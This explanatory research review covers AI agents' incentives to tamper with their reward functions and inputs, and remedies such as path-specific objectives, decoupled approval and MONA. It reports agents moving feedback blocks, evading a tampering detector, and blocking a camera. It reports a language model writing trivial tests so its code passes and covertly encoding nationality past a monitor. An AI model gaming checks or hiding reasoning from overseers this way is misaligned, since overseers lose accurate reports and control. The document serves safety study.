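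Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimization as a fixed-state baseline but don't distinguish between these two versions. Only the version that ignores later changes fits Proposition 1, because the other still counts effects that pass through $\Theta$ and the agent's later actions.

The conclusions about both versions depend on assumptions that appear as missing arrows in the diagrams:

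- The reward function is private: it does not directly affect the state of the world.
- It is uninformative: it tells the agent nothing about how the state will change.
- It is state-based: the reward for a given time depends on the state at that time, and not on which reward function is in place then.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans around changes to its reward function can have no instrumental goal for that function except to preserve it. For an agent that ignores such changes, the first and third assumptions are enough to rule out any instrumental goal to influence the function.

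These assumptions can fail in practice. If other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the function is no longer private, and the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the function is informative, an agent that plans around changes might alter it just to see how the user reacts. Even when the assumptions hold, designers must choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets the user change it.

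### Counterfactual reward functions

A counterfactual reward function uses a fixed safe policy as its baseline. The agent scores the states it actually expects to reach, but with the reward function that would have resulted from following the safe policy. In the grid, that policy could be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

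| Design | Reward function used to score the future | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Whatever function is in place at each time | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, planning around changes | The present one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | The present one | Crosses the user tile and collects diamonds |
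| Counterfactual function | The one a safe policy would have led to | Collects diamonds |

The counterfactual design lets an agent prepare for corrections before they happen. But the agent may still have an incentive to learn more about the counterfactual function, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

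Keeping the reward function unchanged does not prevent input tampering, because the function still rewards fake diamonds in the agent's view. Belief-based rewards address this by scoring the agent's own estimate of the state instead of its latest observation, provided that the reward function can interpret the estimate correctly.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have a supervisor score individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximizes this approval one step at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. The agent learns only from that score.

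Suppose the supervisor's honest scores are 10 for working and 4 for tampering, and tampering adds 16 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 10 for working and 20 for tampering. With decoupling, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so if it tampers with probability $p$, every answer is too high by $16p$ on average. Working then averages $10 + 16p$ and tampering averages $4 + 16p$, so working stays 6 points ahead.

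Uesato and colleagues prove the general version for policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make high-scoring actions more likely. If tampering shifts every score by the same amount, the average update does not change. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the design as a policy baseline that uses a separate sample from the agent's own policy. This baseline changes during training, so the usual convergence results do not automatically apply. Uesato and colleagues prove convergence separately for a simple form of Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action.

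The guarantee can fail if tampering raises only the score for tampering itself. In the example, working would then score 10 on average and tampering $4 + 16p$, so tampering would score higher once $p$ exceeded 3/8. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work in such cases if the agent rarely tampers.

The method was tested in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is a score encoded in the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the score by moving them.

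| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The two approval agents here use policy gradients. Much of the improvement seems to come from one-step approval, which removes any reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling then brings the tampering rate down to that of the agent with secure rewards, which presumably moved the blocks only by accident. The penalty failed because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

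The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed accurate supervision. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent had not taken, which may be harder than judging actions it had taken.

### Estimating the score

With a policy baseline and only one time step, designers can determine the average score by experiment. They can take the default action many times and record how often each value of $\Theta$ occurs, then take action $a$ while setting $\Theta$ to values drawn from that record. This gives the correct average if the background variables are independent, which the structural model already requires.

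Over several time steps, experiments usually cannot determine the score. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove that identification fails if the action affects some variable $W$ along a path that counts, and $W$ affects the outcome along both a path that counts and one that does not. Farquhar and colleagues reverse this condition, stating that the effect is unidentifiable when no such variable exists. Their own example fits the original theorem, because the robust state $S_1$ affects later rewards directly, which counts, and through the delicate state $Z_2$, which does not. Computing the score therefore requires the value $S_1$ would take after $a$ for one path and after $\bar{a}$ for the other.

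Avin and colleagues demonstrate why experiments cannot supply this combination, using two models that give identical results in every experiment. In this adaptation, the state is either 0 or 1, and there are three equally likely background conditions:

| Background condition | Model 1: state after $\bar{a}$, after $a$ | Model 2: state after $\bar{a}$, after $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
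| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, the state is 1 with probability 2/3 after the default action $\bar{a}$ and 1/3 after $a$. Suppose the reward parameter copies the state, and a later reward is 1 if the state and the parameter match and 0 otherwise. The path-specific score of $a$ is then the probability that the state after $a$ matches the parameter that would have followed from $\bar{a}$. This score is 0 in Model 1, where they never match, and 2/3 in Model 2, where they match in two of the three conditions.

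Simulation helps because the designers control the random numbers. They can run the default action, record the delicate state, and then rerun the same episode with action $a$ while holding the delicate state at its recorded values. Or they can assume the two actions' outcomes are independent, which would give a score of 4/9 in this example. A simulator therefore always gives a definite score, but two simulators could match every experiment on the real system and still give different scores.

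A poor estimate does not bring the incentive back as long as the estimate does not depend on the action being scored, but it can still make the agent pursue the wrong thing. The fixed-state baseline avoids the identification problem because the designers already know the current reward function and only have to predict how the agent's actions will affect the robust state.

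## Checking the result: experiments and remaining failures

An agent trained on the path-specific objective has no incentive to control the delicate state, but it may still affect that state while doing its task. Farquhar and colleagues studied such agents in two simulations. The delicate state is a person's position in one and users' preferences in the other. The agent cannot change its reward function in either simulation, so neither tests reward tampering.

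### Barging past a person

In the first simulation, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives too late and gets a reward of 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path.

The researchers also scored each agent with a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. The agents did not train on this return, because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

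| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Reward with barging penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent uses a fixed-state baseline, so it scores its options as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, the short path is worth nothing and barging doesn't help.

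The agent in the last row has a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the baseline reflects this, and the agent deliberately takes the short path. The agent incurs a penalty of 11 each time it barges, so the gap between its two returns implies that it barged in about 5% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since an agent that refused the short path after an accident would do the same harm and get less reward. The flexibility is less desirable when the delicate state is a reward function. If an accident corrupted the function, an agent that used the current function as its baseline would pursue the corrupted one from then on.

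### Drifting preferences

The second experiment uses a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike designed in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks choose which type of article to show each visitor and receive a reward of 1 per click. Users visit more often after they click, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The networks learn from their predictions, and every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. Under standard training, the networks learn to favour predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

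Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with earning repeat visits through good service. They calculated the score that decides which networks get copied using preferences from a baseline instead of the users' actual preferences. They tried three baselines: the users' initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

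Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. It also made the networks more accurate, and more accurate networks show people the same topics more often.

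None of the baselines stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. Removing the incentive to manipulate users therefore cannot prevent all of the harm, since some of it comes from recommending anything at all and some from recommending well.

### Harm without an incentive

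The same kind of harm can affect a reward function. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a fourth option, Shortcut, which speeds up its work by deleting files. One of those files happens to set the reward parameter $\Theta$, and without it the program defaults to 5.

| Decision | Output $S$ | $\Theta$ afterwards | Ordinary reward | Score with $\Theta$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
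| Tamper | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 12 | 5 | 60 | 12 |

The path-specific agent chooses Shortcut because 12 is more than 10. It has no incentive to change $\Theta$, since its score would be 12 whatever happened to $\Theta$, but it corrupts the reward function anyway. A standard agent would also choose Shortcut, for a reward of 60, so the new objective changes only the agent's reason for the choice.

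The objective does help when the harmful option is worse at the task. If Shortcut produced an output of only 9, a standard agent would still choose it for a reward of 45, while the path-specific agent would go back to working. The path-specific agent therefore leaves the reward function intact only if the most productive option happens not to change it.

In this example the damage only rescales later rewards, but in the grid world with rocks and diamonds, a similar accident could flip a weight. An agent that used the current reward function as its baseline would then start collecting rocks. A counterfactual reward function would avoid this, as long as the safe policy that defines it starts before the accident.

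### When effects go together

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that such harm can be systematic. They were criticising a design by Carey and colleagues in which a recommender chooses posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had not changed.

Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with opponents to sell more items. The game offers a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with the flashy sword will credit the sword and buy one. To protect the player's ranking of the items, the designers have the algorithm predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same. If a match against either sword would teach the player only that swords are useful, the algorithm predicts that they will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases. It then has no incentive to favor the opponent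 with the flashy sword.

But a match can also change what the player knows about the game. Suppose losing to the flashy sword teaches the player about upgrades, which they would buy for a longsword too. The algorithm predicts more spending after that match even with the ranking held fixed, so it chooses the opponent with the flashy sword, and the player's ranking shifts as well. If knowledge and ranking nearly always change together, the algorithm will act much as if it were trying to manipulate the ranking.

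Designers could protect the player's knowledge in the same way, but each variable they protect leaves the algorithm with one less way to increase purchases. If they protected everything that affects purchases, the algorithm would do no better than choosing opponents at random.

In reply, a coauthor of the incentive paper agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from influence, especially if it is correlated with utility. The coauthor defended the narrower claim that the concept identifies an agent's instrumental goals. This is also why the 2021 paper changed Carey and colleagues' 2020 term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong responded that the problem was more dangerous than the coauthor suggested, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The new name makes the claim more accurate, but it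 does not help a designer whose agent behaves this way.

### Impact incentives

Carey later defined a separate concept, the impact incentive, that includes side effects. It compares the value of a variable $W$ under an optimal policy $\pi$ with its value under a baseline policy $\pi'$. Given a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c$, an impact incentive exists if every optimal policy satisfies

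$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\right] > c.$$

In the example with $\Theta$ held at 1, Shortcut is the only optimal choice. If the baseline policy is to work, $\Theta$ is 5 under the optimal policy and 1 under the baseline, a distance of 4. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on $\Theta$ for any threshold below 4, although it has no instrumental control incentive.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to utility. The two paths can be separate. If the decision cannot reach $W$, then $W$ is the same under every policy. If it cannot reach utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the distance can be zero. Any decision worth analysing affects utility, so the test rules out only the variables that the agent cannot influence. Designers need estimates of the actual effects to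 know which of the remaining variables matter.

An impact measure can limit such effects by penalising the agent for moving a variable away from a baseline. Suppose the agent loses $\lambda$ points for each unit of change in $\Theta$. Shortcut then scores $12 - 4\lambda$, so the agent prefers to work if $\lambda$ is more than 0.5. The designers would have to calculate this penalty somewhere the agent cannot reach.

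Carey points out that an impact measure creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects, because the agent now has a reason to keep that variable near the baseline. If the baseline is the current reward function, the agent has a reason to prevent the user from correcting it. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is intentional manipulation and some drift is acceptable, and impact measures when designers can specify how the variable should behave. A correctable reward function does not fully match either case, because designers want to allow the user's changes but avoid accidental ones.

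### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases like Shortcut by assuming that the delicate state is stable. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A similar example from computer security is making users type out a command before they delete a repository, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete it. Path-specific objectives are for systems like these, where accidents are unlikely but deliberate harm is easy.

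One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but no one has a general way to prove that a state is stable. By definition, some behaviour can harm a manipulable state, so no such state is safe under every possible behaviour. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and has to be tested empirically.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward functions that designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand competing attempts at persuasion. The assumption seems plausible for a reward program on a separate computer that the agent's ordinary work never touches. It is harder to defend for a reward function that learns from conversations with users, because the agent constantly influences those conversations. Stability may also decline as agents improve, since an agent that searches more widely for ways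 to raise its output is more likely to find something like Shortcut.

### Errors in the diagram

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that designers have marked as delicate. Suppose the reward function in the worked example reads the agent's output from a counter, and the agent can alter the counter. An option called Miscount produces a real output of 3 but a reading of 30. With $\Theta$ held at 1, Miscount scores 30, more than any other option.

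Unlike the agent that takes the shortcut, this agent has an incentive to tamper. The designers missed it because their diagram shows output feeding directly into reward, with no counter in between. Miscount would score 3 if they added the counter and held it at its accurate setting, but they would first have to realize that the counter was missing.

Observing the system may not reveal a missing arrow. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, the decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and a variable $W$ copies it. Utility is $W + D$ in the first model and $2D$ in the second, which has no arrow from $W$ to utility. Every policy produces the same results in both models, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on $W$. If the agent chooses 1 and someone sets $W$ to 0, utility falls from 2 to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second. Engineers can often test a reward process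 this way, by editing a parameter directly and checking whether the rewards change.

The result can also depend on which part of the system the modeller treats as the agent, as in the actor-critic example. Carey shows that a Q-learning program can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state if the whole program is the agent, but not if the agent is only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

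Carey also considers whether designers could extract the causal structure from the agent itself. Richens and Everitt argue that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to perform well under a wide enough range of changes. But this knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or use it.

### Ignoring later rewards

Designers can also stop optimizing for later rewards altogether, as in decoupled approval. They then no longer need to list every variable that could affect those rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$, the agent maximizes

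$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use Theorem 18 to compare the agent's incentives under ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the current action through every later state to a later reward, so the agent can have an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes and no path leads from them to a utility node, so the agent can have an incentive to control only the current step's state, reward and approval. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

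In the worked example, the incentive to tamper depends on when a change to $\Theta$ takes effect. If it takes effect immediately, tampering still gives a reward of 20, so the agent still has a reason to tamper. If it takes effect only at the next step, tampering gives 4 and working gives 10. The shortcut would give 12, but an overseer who foresaw the damage could reduce their approval of the shortcut by more than 2 points, which would put it below working.

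The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests became part of the reward function for the code, so writing bad ones was close to reward function tampering. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times on an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

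In another environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by describing applicants of one nationality more favourably and then using that tone to decide. A monitor that checked for references to nationality did not catch this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

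The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves sensor tampering. An agent on a small grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The camera affects when the episode ends but not the points for each box, so this is only a partial model of input tampering.

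Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from the data that the original team released, and adds a small experiment with a learned source of approval:

| Training | Tampering | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published result but do not replicate it independently, because Heath did not repeat the full training. For the last row, Heath trained classifiers to predict intended behaviour and tampering, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It usually failed at the task, so the absence of tampering may only show that it had learned very little.

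Exact approval is also a generous assumption, because the original team computed it from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which the designers of a real system would not have. They found that MONA could tolerate noisy approval, but with a lot of noise the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do well, and looking too far ahead brought the tampering back. In a separate test, they started from an agent that always tampered, and MONA training removed the behaviour.

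Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the loan environment, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model detected it. The path-specific objective similarly requires that the baseline not depend on the action being scored.

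MONA's main drawback is lower performance. An agent that learns only plans its overseer can recognize as good will miss good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

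An agent trained with MONA may still tamper over several steps. An action that looks good in the short term may happen to create an opportunity to tamper, which the agent can then exploit in a single step. The agent may also tamper in pursuit of goals it learned from other parts of its training, even though MONA does not reward it for doing so.
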